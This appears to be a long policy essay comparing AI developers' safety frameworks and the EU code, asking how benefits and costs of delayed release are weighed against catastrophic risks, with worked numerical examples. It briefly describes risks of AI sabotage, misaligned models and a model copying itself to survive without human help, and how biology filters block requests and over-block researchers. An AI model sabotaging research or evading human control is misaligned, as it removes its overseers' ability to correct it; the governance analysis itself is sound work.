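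The cost of not deploying played a small part in these rules. Anthropic wrote that it had "weighed the risks and benefits of frontier model development" when it set the standards, but gave no figures. It set a weapons threshold partly because it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve at the same pace. It held off on setting a threshold for cyberattacks, and one reason it gave was that defenders might use the same abilities. Both decisions are risk-risk tradeoffs. Anthropic did not mention patients who might wait longer for a treatment in its reasoning for any threshold.

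Once a model had crossed a threshold, the company could consider the downsides of restricting it only when choosing among equally safe temporary measures, and it would then choose the one that changed its customers' experience least. A large benefit could not make up for a missing safeguard, so a model that would have saved many lives was subject to the same delay as one that wrote advertising copy.

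A footnote allowed one exception. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its model would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to act. This was an argument from marginal risk, and such arguments become unreliable when the baseline rises as other models are released. Anthropic had guarded against this elsewhere. For the weapons threshold, it compared what an attacker could do with the model to what the same attacker could have done with the online resources of 2023, so a rival's release in 2025 would not make the next Claude look safer.

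Anthropic began using the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without having established that any model had crossed the threshold. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) called the costs to its own operations reasonable and said the policy had pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous requests. It did not estimate the safeguards' costs to users.

The early promise fixed what would happen at a threshold, but Anthropic could still move the threshold or redefine the safeguards. In October 2024 it downgraded one threshold, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, to a checkpoint that called for more testing. It also extended the time between full rounds of tests from three months to six. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that one round had been three days late and that some tests had not been designed to establish the safety margin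 the first version required. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it narrowed that standard, which no longer required Anthropic to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that attackers were more likely to get dangerous help by bypassing the public model's safeguards than by stealing the files.

### Why Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise

Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic said that thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they were harmless, but passing did not show that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

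Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as models crossed thresholds, but they had been slow to do so. Some of the safeguards it expected to need next were ones no single company could achieve. RAND, for example, had described a level of security intended to stop the most capable state hackers and judged it "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future requirements loosely enough to meet them, but thought this would go against the purpose of the policy. Instead, it separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

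Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, justifies the change mainly by arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections. The least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

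Whether a lone pause does harm depends on how much a careful developer's presence reduces the danger from other developers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals' models carry a 9 percent chance of catastrophe and Anthropic's add 1 percentage point. If Anthropic stopped for good, that point would disappear, and the world would become less safe only if the loss of Anthropic's research and influence pushed the rivals' risk above 10 percent. Its presence would therefore have to be cutting their risk by more than a tenth. If its own models added 5 points, it would have to be cutting the rivals' risk by more than a third. The argument that a lone pause does harm thus becomes harder to sustain as the company's models become more dangerous.

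The argument is also stronger against a permanent halt than against a short one. During a three-month delay, safety researchers could keep working with the models they already had, and the company would probably keep some of its influence with governments.

However, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) acknowledged that a leading company may speed up its competitors. They can train their own models on the answers of the leader's models, a practice called distillation, and they can infer its methods. The leader's commercial success also attracts investment to the field. If these effects are large, a pause by the leader would slow some of its rivals too. Anthropic considers it unclear whether faster progress raises or lowers the total risk, because speed leaves less time for safety research and regulation but might preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. This uncertainty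 weakens any confident claim that pausing alone would be harmful.

### When Anthropic still promises to delay

Version 3 includes three commitments that depend on what competitors do. The promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, a term Anthropic uses only for models that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
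| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is about to develop one | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of that kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
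| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic has deliberately made no promise to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, because it believes that pausing alone would then do harm. Its two promises to delay also take effect only if it has good evidence about its rivals, which it concedes it will often lack. Anthropic is therefore released from its commitment to wait when it is uncertain about competitors, whereas uncertainty about a model's abilities used to count in favour of stronger safeguards.

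A model that could help terrorists build a biological weapon but could not automate AI research would not trigger the promises to delay. Anthropic says it will keep safeguards against that danger at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 (April 2026) that it may also pause in other circumstances, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. These statements leave the company to decide at the time whether to pause.

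Much depends on the threshold for automated research, so changes to its definition matter. Under version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model could cross it by replacing all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold could also be crossed if AI progress reached twice the rate expected without significant help from AI, automation was a plausible cause, and there were signs that progress could speed up further. In July, Anthropic added to this second test that progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly.

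Suppose the rate of progress would have halved, but AI researchers restore it to its former level. They have doubled the rate compared with what it would have been without them, so the April wording could have counted this as crossing the threshold, but the July wording does not. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and progress here is steady. The reasoning is sensible, though the revision also postpones the point at which the company might have to delay.

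Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. The earlier threshold covered significant help with weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. The new one also covers weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, but a model crosses it only if it can stand in for one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

### The determination that benefits justify risks

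Under version 3, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must include a risk-benefit determination, in which the company explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks it has found and, if so, why. This gives benefits a formal place in the framework that they did not have in 2025.

Anthropic has not specified how to make this determination. It doesn't have to estimate benefits in lives or money, compare a release now with a release in six months, or say who benefits. The requirement is also one-sided. Anthropic must justify the risks it takes, and can cite a model's benefits to do so, but it need not estimate what the public loses when it withholds a model.

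The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. They then share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of the policy. The process is stricter if Anthropic concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to that risk. It must then compare itself with competitors, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument that it adds little risk plays a "major role", the board and the Trust must approve the report.

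An extra check is reasonable here, but someone has to decide whether the marginal argument plays a major role, and the policy has the Responsible Scaling Officer interpret its terms. That officer is one of the two people who would otherwise have the final say. The stricter process also doesn't apply if the company concludes that the overall risk is low without needing the marginal argument.

### Whose benefits the February report counted

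Anthropic made the first determination in its Risk Report of February 2026. It judged the risk to be low or very low in each of the four areas it examined: sabotage by AI models, automated research, known types of chemical and biological weapons, and new types of these weapons. It concluded that its development and deployment so far "pass a societal cost-benefit test" because they keep the company in a position to do beneficial things.

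According to the report, Anthropic wants to put extra effort into uses such as medicine and education, develop safety practices cheap enough for other companies to adopt, and inform governments and the public about AI. Examples include discounts of 70 to 75 percent for nonprofit organisations, published methods for testing models, and advice on legislation. The report is deliberately limited to what Anthropic adds beyond the rest of the industry.

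That restriction is correct, since the cost of delay also excludes whatever other models can supply. But the report's question is whether the world is better off with Anthropic among the companies with the most capable models. Someone deciding on a delay needs to know how much better off people would be with a particular model in March than in June. Even if Anthropic is enormously valuable, people could lose very little from a three-month delay. The company could also add little overall but have one especially useful model that is worth releasing early.

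According to the report, more than 10,000 scientists had used Anthropic's tools for searching and interpreting scientific literature in the previous 28 days. This count of users is the closest thing to a measure of benefit in the benefits section. Estimating the cost of delay from it would require knowing how much longer the scientists' work would have taken with the best alternative, and whether the time saved led to any discoveries. Anthropic estimates neither of these, nor its overall benefits.

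Anthropic explained that its argument did not need to rely much on benefits while risks were low, and that the section on benefits might matter more if risks rose. This is fair when the risk is negligible, because even modest benefits then outweigh it. But the company also said its effect on the industry's speed was difficult to analyse. If that effect turned out to be large and harmful, a list of benefits would not show that they outweighed it.

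The finding of low risk was partly a matter of judgment. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the report's section on automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 of its own employees, because Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the relevant tests. Employees who work with a model every day are well placed to judge it, but they also work for the company that wants to release it, and 16 is a small sample.

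### The August report and Model 2

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developers' intentions) from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, which it called Model 2, that it had no plans to release publicly. In September Anthropic was still citing this Risk Report when it described the risks of newer models.

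In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a detailed review of the document, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic had again concluded that its AI development passes a cost-benefit test. The benefits Anthropic listed included its support for safety legislation, its work on safeguards, its openness about its own failures, and its cautious handling of Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public in April. Mowshowitz thought some of these claims had merit, but read them mainly as an argument that Anthropic's good example makes up for its part in pushing AI forward.

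The list, as Mowshowitz relays it, is still about the value of the company and includes nothing about what outsiders would gain from Model 2 or lose without it. He suggests that Anthropic may have kept the model internal because the company had specialised it for its own work, considered it too dangerous to release, or feared that a release would help competitors catch up.

The loss from withholding Model 2 depends heavily on the measure used. On a general index of ability, Model 2 scored 1.5 points above Anthropic's other models. Mowshowitz equates that lead with about a month of progress, though he suspects this understates the gap. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, against 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview and 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. If Model 2 is only a month ahead in most fields, an ordinary customer loses little. A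 laboratory that could use it for research might lose more, unless the model's skills are specific to Anthropic's systems.

Keeping the model inside the company removes only some of the danger. Outsiders cannot ask it for help with a weapon or train a rival model on its answers. But Anthropic's employees still use it, so it could damage the company's research or help produce a flawed successor. Someone could also steal it. Meanwhile, Anthropic gets a better research tool that nobody else has. If that tool speeds up the development of more powerful models, withholding it from the public may do little to slow the race the company says it worries about.

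The August report contains some of the numbers needed to compare risks and benefits. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated the chance that a given group would try to develop a new biological weapon, and the chance that an attempt would succeed, at 1 to 10 percent each. It put the chance that someone would then use the weapon, or let it escape, at 5 to 20 percent per decade. It treated an overall risk of 1 in 50 per decade as the high end, while other estimates went as low as 1 in 20,000. Mowshowitz considers even the high figure too low.

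Anthropic noted that a 1 percent annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected losses of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If that figure is $200 billion, the event would cost $20 trillion. A risk of 1 in 50 per decade is about 0.2 percent a year, which gives an expected loss of $40 billion a year. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a new model would raise this risk by a tenth. The release would then add $4 billion a year in expected losses, or roughly $330 million a month. A delay that removed the extra risk while it lasted would be worthwhile only if each month of waiting cost people less than that.

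Anthropic thinks the worst weapons could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, which would raise the break-even figure to $3.3 billion a month. At the bottom of its range of probabilities, the figure would fall to a few million dollars a month. This range is too wide to settle a release decision, which would also require a missing estimate of how much a month of earlier access is worth to users. Anthropic knows who uses its models and for what, so it could at least try to make that estimate.

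### Whether a threshold should give way to benefits

Mowshowitz defends the original idea of a threshold as a promise made in advance. A company about to release a model has already paid for the training and may have customers waiting, so it will find reasons why the threshold should not count this time. He therefore wants developers to honour thresholds even when they have come to think a particular one is silly, and to accept a real sacrifice in doing so. If they weigh the benefits again at release, the promise no longer constrains them, because a capable model always offers large benefits.

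He doesn't think thresholds should be permanent, because he argues that a company would never dare to adopt a strict rule if it could never relax it. But he wants companies to require much stronger evidence than they do now before they change a rule, especially when a pending release prompts the change. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made good decisions about which models to release.

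Anthropic answers, in its explanation of version 3.0, that a company cannot follow a rule mechanically if it can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. Someone writing a threshold in 2023 also had to guess what models would be like in 2026. A mistaken threshold could hold back a useful model for years while less careful companies supplied the same abilities. On this view, keeping the promise would make the public wait longer for useful models without delivering the safety that was supposed to justify the delay.

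Critics can fairly reply that the old policy already dealt with ambiguity. It required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed the weapons threshold if the company could not rule that out, and Anthropic did so in 2025. Anthropic says its staff developed safeguards faster because release depended on them. Ambiguous tests made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act, but the threshold still worked inside Anthropic.

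The critics' position is weaker where a safeguard is impossible to build. If no company can protect a model from the best state hackers, any company that keeps a strict promise must halt indefinitely. Anthropic can reasonably say that such a halt would leave AI development to others. One response is that the 2025 footnote already allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival had already gone ahead without them. Anthropic could have kept the promise and used the exception if needed. Instead it changed the rule before the situation arose, and gave up the chance to learn whether competitors would have followed its example.

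Defenders of the new commitments can point out that Anthropic still offers to match competitors who take strong precautions. That gives each company some reason to be careful, provided the others can see what it is doing. But if every developer waits for strong evidence that the others are safe, none of them has to move first. The offer would work better if outside inspectors could supply that evidence, and Anthropic itself says that third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

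Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic cannot be objective about whether its own existence benefits the world. The company has a partial defence, because its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer also had the final say on thresholds under the old policy. But they were deciding whether a model had a particular ability, which outsiders could test. Outsiders will find it much harder to check a claim that the company's good influence outweighs its risks when the company gives no estimate of either.

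Self-assessment has also failed in practice. Anthropic's February report counted automatic filters among its main protections against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reported that those filters were off for many contractor conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, so this gap existed when Anthropic declared the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees with the company that the main worry is the likelihood of similar mistakes, and he credits it with disclosing its failures. Critics have also questioned whether Anthropic follows its own procedures. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company owed the public an updated analysis when it announced Mythos Preview and did not provide one.

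Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed the Trust to demand an external review of a Risk Report, though according to Mowshowitz the Trust did not do so in August. A review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers would examine the company's reasoning and could disagree in public, but they could not stop a release.

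The two sides disagree more than they need to, because a company can weigh benefits and still bind itself in advance. The drug-approval thresholds that Isakov and colleagues calculated take account of both kinds of mistake, and the regulator can still set them before it sees the trial results. A developer could likewise publish its estimates of the harm from wrongful release and from wrongful delay before training a model, use them to set the threshold and the longest delay it would accept, and then keep to both. Anthropic came close to this in 2025, when it said it had weighed risks and benefits in setting its standards. But it didn't publish how it had weighed them, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the thresholds were too strict or too lenient.

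## What the other developers' frameworks and the EU code say about benefits

Anthropic now has to explain in each Risk Report whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. OpenAI has made no similar promise. It cites benefits as its reason for building AI, but under its rules, the decision to release a model depends only on whether the remaining risk is low enough. The European Union's code of practice uses the same kind of test. In 2025, xAI went further and allowed for cases in which the benefits of a release outweigh a known danger.

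A company that says AI will cure diseases has stated a purpose, but it is weighing benefits only if a larger benefit could change its decision about a particular model.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI research that improves AI itself. OpenAI mentions a benefit of each. Biological ability, for example, helps with "unlocking discoveries and cures" but can also make weapons easier to build.

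OpenAI sets thresholds for the abilities it tracks, and its criteria for choosing those abilities don't include benefits. The ability must be one that could plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability, existing tools must not already make the same harm possible, and the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

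A model that reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold needs safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, and OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified those safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI staff, judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It considers the model's capabilities, the harm the model could do, how well the safeguards work, and the danger from other companies' models. Under these criteria, as under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a model that speeds up vaccine research gets no more leeway than an equally dangerous model with smaller benefits.

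The group tries to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", but it considers inconvenience to users only when choosing among measures that are safe enough. The cybersecurity threshold comes closer to weighing benefits against risks. OpenAI says it worries that automation could upset the balance between attackers and defenders, which implies that a model's help to defenders should count. OpenAI doesn't explain how to measure that balance.

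OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains, though the board can reverse the decision. The chief executive may consider patients or revenue when deciding. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but not for decisions to withhold a model, so the public is less likely to see the reasoning behind a wrongful delay.

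AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the 2025 text as clearer than the previous version but criticizes it for not stating how much assurance the safeguards must provide. Unless OpenAI states how much risk it will accept, outsiders can't tell whether it holds back too many models or too few.

OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are demanding, but OpenAI sets none like them for the Safety Advisory Group, which also takes the danger from rival models into account whenever it judges safeguards. Under its rules, OpenAI does not consider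 that a rival's release also reduces the benefits lost by delaying.

### The legal version and the promised rewrite

OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules. It covers smaller disasters, including single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and mentions benefits only in the introduction. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, OpenAI considers how large and probable the harm is, whether the safeguards are proportionate to it, and how much margin to leave for error. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not release the model without further safeguards. The framework gives no figure for what is too high.

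When OpenAI (2026) announced this document, it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. Three months later, it was rewriting the framework. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* linked the rewrite to Astra, a model that was approaching the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Much of the existing text dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

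OpenAI does not appear to have published its rewritten Preparedness Framework by early November. On 1 September its *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical under the existing framework, although OpenAI had said in the 2025 text that it expected to update the rules before any model reached that level. Its *Safety* page lists a revised Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, among the announcements from 7 October to 9 November, but no new Preparedness Framework.

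OpenAI was still using the Critical rating on 5 November, when it released the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI's researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla classed as high severity. OpenAI can evidently count some benefits, but under the 2025 rules such a count does not affect whether the safeguards are considered good enough.

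At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed standards for the whole industry. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds. OpenAI favours basing these on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. Delay at a threshold like this would hold back more benefits than delay at a threshold for a single dangerous skill. A developer can often block help with cyberattacks and release the rest of a model, but perplexity tracks general ability, so a halt would keep the model from cancer researchers as well as hackers. OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future, which means it considers no benefit large enough to justify losing that control.

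### The EU code

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, which leaves out benefits. The law requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. They can follow a code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

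Under that chapter, a developer divides each systemic risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do. The developer explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable and adds a safety margin for uncertainty. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, allows development, release or use only when the developer has found the corresponding risk acceptable.

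Each developer must define "acceptable" risk and justify its definition. It could set a more lenient standard for an ability that does a great deal of good, but the code has no method for doing so. In its report to the EU's AI Office, the developer must explain why the risks are acceptable, but need not estimate what Europeans would lose by waiting. In the preamble, the signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where there is too little evidence for a complete assessment. The preamble also lists supporting innovation as an aim, but gives no guidance for when the two conflict.

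| Question | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) | EU code, Safety and Security chapter (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where do benefits appear? | In the statement of purpose and the descriptions of abilities | In the introduction | In the preamble, as support for innovation |
| Do they affect the threshold? | No, except perhaps through the balance between cyberattack and defence | No | Only if a developer builds them into its own criteria |
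| Do they affect the test for release? | No | No | Only if a developer builds them into its own criteria |
| Whose benefits? | All of humanity's | All of humanity's | Not specified |
| Who decides on a release? | The chief executive or a delegate, subject to the board | The same people | The developer, which must justify its decision to the AI Office |
| Is there a method or number for weighing benefits? | No | No | No |
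| Can a rival's release relax the rules? | Yes, under strict conditions | It has no such clause | Yes, for protection against theft |

Under METR's template for the EU code, strict protection of a model's files is unnecessary if anyone can already download a more capable model. This is a reasonable use of marginal risk, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

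Companies revise their frameworks often, so the descriptions below apply only to the versions named.

In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI accepted that a model's expected benefits might outweigh a risk found by a particular test. For example, releasing a model that could help with cyberattacks might still be right if it helped defenders more than attackers, or if it reduced the total number of catastrophes in some other way. This is a risk-risk tradeoff of the kind Graham and Wiener described, applied to the decision about release. xAI also set a numerical limit for risk, requiring a model to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted requests in its tests. It had no comparable measure of benefits, so it could invoke the exception without showing how large the benefits were.

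Google DeepMind acknowledged in the first version of its framework, in May 2024, that tighter security could slow innovation and reduce access to AI. It wrote of balancing these effects against the risks but did not explain how. In February 2025 it added that its own use of the safeguards might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. OpenAI's clause on rivals is much narrower because it requires a confirmed release and a public acknowledgement.

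Meta's February 2025 framework described the potential benefits to society as the reason for developing advanced AI. Its thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta's model might not cross the threshold. In that case, Meta would have no requirement to relax and no change to announce. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework influenced OpenAI's criteria for choosing which abilities to track.

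Microsoft's framework, also from February 2025, compared a model with the tools people already had, including downloadable models. Microsoft promised to pause if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce. In the same month, Amazon promised not to deploy a model that exceeded its thresholds without appropriate safeguards. Taken literally, these promises mean that neither company could go ahead without adequate safeguards, whatever the benefits. But words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate" leave the companies considerable discretion.

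That vagueness is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured risk relative to competitors. The scores cover written commitments and may not reflect what the companies do in practice. But a company that does not state how much risk it accepts cannot show that it accepts more when the benefits are larger.

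Californian law gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Stelling and colleagues note that a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that makes a precise promise risks a fine if it releases a model in breach of it, but the law has no equivalent penalty for wrongly delaying a release.

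### Starting from an acceptable level of risk

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a more explicit approach in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Unlike a capability threshold, which describes what a model can do, a risk threshold defines how much harm is too much. For example, it might forbid any release that adds more than a set number of percentage points to the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage.

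Whoever sets the acceptable level of risk can take benefits into account, because people may reasonably accept more risk from a technology that does more good. Koessler and colleagues thought estimates of AI risk were too unreliable to decide individual releases. They recommended that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. They considered regulators the most legitimate choice to set the acceptable level.

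Suppose, for example, that a model without safeguards would enable 50 more groups to build a weapon. Each group has a 1 percent chance of trying each year, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success. Each group adds 0.05 percentage points to the yearly risk, so all 50 add about 2.5 points. If the regulator will accept an increase of 0.1 points, the model may help no more than two groups, so its safeguards must stop the other 48, or 96 percent. If the regulator will accept 0.5 points because of the model's medical benefits, the safeguards need to stop only 40 groups, or 80 percent.

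The developer could set either requirement before testing the model. If it can build an 80 percent filter in one month but needs six months for a 96 percent filter, the choice of acceptable risk determines whether patients wait five months longer. The calculation shows what people would have to believe about the benefits to prefer 0.5 points to 0.1, though not that 0.5 is the right figure. It also lets critics dispute each estimate separately.

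Later work on risk management developed the first half of this idea further than the second. Stelling and colleagues ask developers to state the greatest probability and severity of harm they will tolerate, then choose measurable warning signs and matching tests of the safeguards. If a model shows a warning sign and the safeguards fail the matching test, the developer should pause. They want the tolerance to be explicit because a company otherwise sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, where outsiders can't easily examine it. The same reasoning applies to the value a company places on earlier access.

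### When a safeguard costs too much

British safety law includes costs differently, by requiring employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed underground, the Court of Appeal interpreted this as a comparison between the risk and the money, time or trouble needed to avoid it. An employer could refuse a precaution only if these were grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

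Engineers call this keeping risk as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, combined it with fixed limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for the public, should normally be unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below about 1 in a million, regulators would not usually ask for further safeguards. Between these limits, employers must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than it was worth.

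As a formula, an employer must adopt a safeguard unless

cost of the safeguard > D × value of the harm it is expected to prevent.

The factor D is greater than 1, so the employer must sometimes spend more than the expected benefit. No law fixes its size, but at the 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, regulators suggested factors from 2 to 10, depending on the risk and who faced it.

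The rule works well for an AI safeguard that costs only money. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing costs. If the extra computing cost $100 million and D were 3, OpenAI would have to keep the monitoring as long as it was expected to prevent at least $33 million of harm.

The rule works badly when a safeguard delays deployment and people die as a result. In the earlier example of a model that would save 1,000 lives a month, a three-month delay led to 3,000 deaths. With D set at 10, the developer would have to wait even if the delay was expected to prevent only 300 deaths. Requiring a company to spend heavily on other people's safety makes sense, but the patients are also other people, and the rule gives no reason to count each of their lives as a tenth of someone else's. A developer should therefore apply the factor only to its own expenses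 and lost profits, and give equal weight to the deaths a delay causes and the deaths it prevents.

### Whether lost revenue is enough of a reminder

A good argument for leaving benefits out of a framework is that a company already has a strong reason to avoid delay, which loses it sales. It has less reason to worry about a disaster, because most of the victims would be other people. If a model caused a pandemic that cost $20 trillion, a developer worth $1 trillion could lose at most its own value, a twentieth of the damage. Rules that consider only risk would help correct this imbalance, and adding benefits would partly undo that.

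OpenAI wrote that its pause in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". It wanted shared standards so that more cautious developers would not fall behind, but it did not estimate what its users had lost because of the pause.

The main reply is that sales reflect only part of what the public loses. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, with most of the rest going to consumers. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that American users had gained about $97 billion from generative AI in the previous year beyond what they paid for it, while the main developers took in roughly $7 billion from them.

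Neither figure measures the cost of delay. Collis and Brynjolfsson asked people what they would need to be paid to give up generative AI, but someone waiting for a new model still has the old ones. The gap between revenue and public benefit is probably largest in research. A laboratory might pay $1,000 a month for a model that brings forward a treatment worth $100 million to patients. If the developer delays the model, it loses $1,000 a month in revenue, and the patients' loss does not appear in its accounts.

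Lost revenue can also overstate the public's loss. Suppose a million customers who would have paid $20 a month for a delayed model buy a rival's model at the same price, which is worth $2 a month less to them. The developer loses $20 million a month in sales, most of which its rival gains, while the customers lose only $2 million a month in value. A company guided by revenue may therefore hurry to release a model to people with good alternatives while underestimating how much it matters to a few scientists who have none.

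Whether a framework should leave benefits out thus depends on two shares. If a company receives a share s of the benefits of early release and would bear a share h of the losses from a disaster, its own interest is to wait when

h × (reduction in the chance of disaster) × (loss in a disaster) > s × (benefit per month) × (months of delay).

This matches the public's break-even rule only if h and s are equal. With Nordhaus's 2.2 percent for s and 5 percent for h, the company would be too cautious even without a framework. But it would bear the full 5 percent only if investigators traced the disaster to its model and the courts made it pay. If there were a one-in-ten chance of that, h would fall to 0.5 percent, and the company would be too eager to release. Competition would make it more eager still, since expecting to lose customers to rivals raises its private cost of waiting. A framework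 based only on risk would make the company more cautious, which helps if h is 0.5 percent but makes the problem worse if h is 5 percent.

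## Biology safeguards and what they cost researchers

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and in July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can operate a computer on the user's behalf. Neither company could rule out that its model would help someone with little training make a biological weapon, so both added new filters that block some biology requests. The thresholds restricted what the models would answer but did not stop their release. This mainly hindered biologists, who get a refusal or a weaker model's answer to some of their questions.

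### How the filters and exemptions work

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the filters, called classifiers, as separate language models that check requests and answers in real time and block prohibited ones. To train them, Anthropic writes rules that sort uses of the model into three groups: prohibited, permissible but close to dangerous, and clearly harmless. It then generates examples of each and trains the classifiers to tell them apart. The 2025 classifiers covered only a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and Anthropic said it might turn them off if Opus 4 was found to be below the threshold.

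Like Anthropic, OpenAI added its filter as a precaution. It treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology under its Preparedness Framework without definite evidence that the agent had reached that threshold, and did the same with GPT-5 in August. In OpenAI's filter, a fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a more capable model then checks those for dangerous content.

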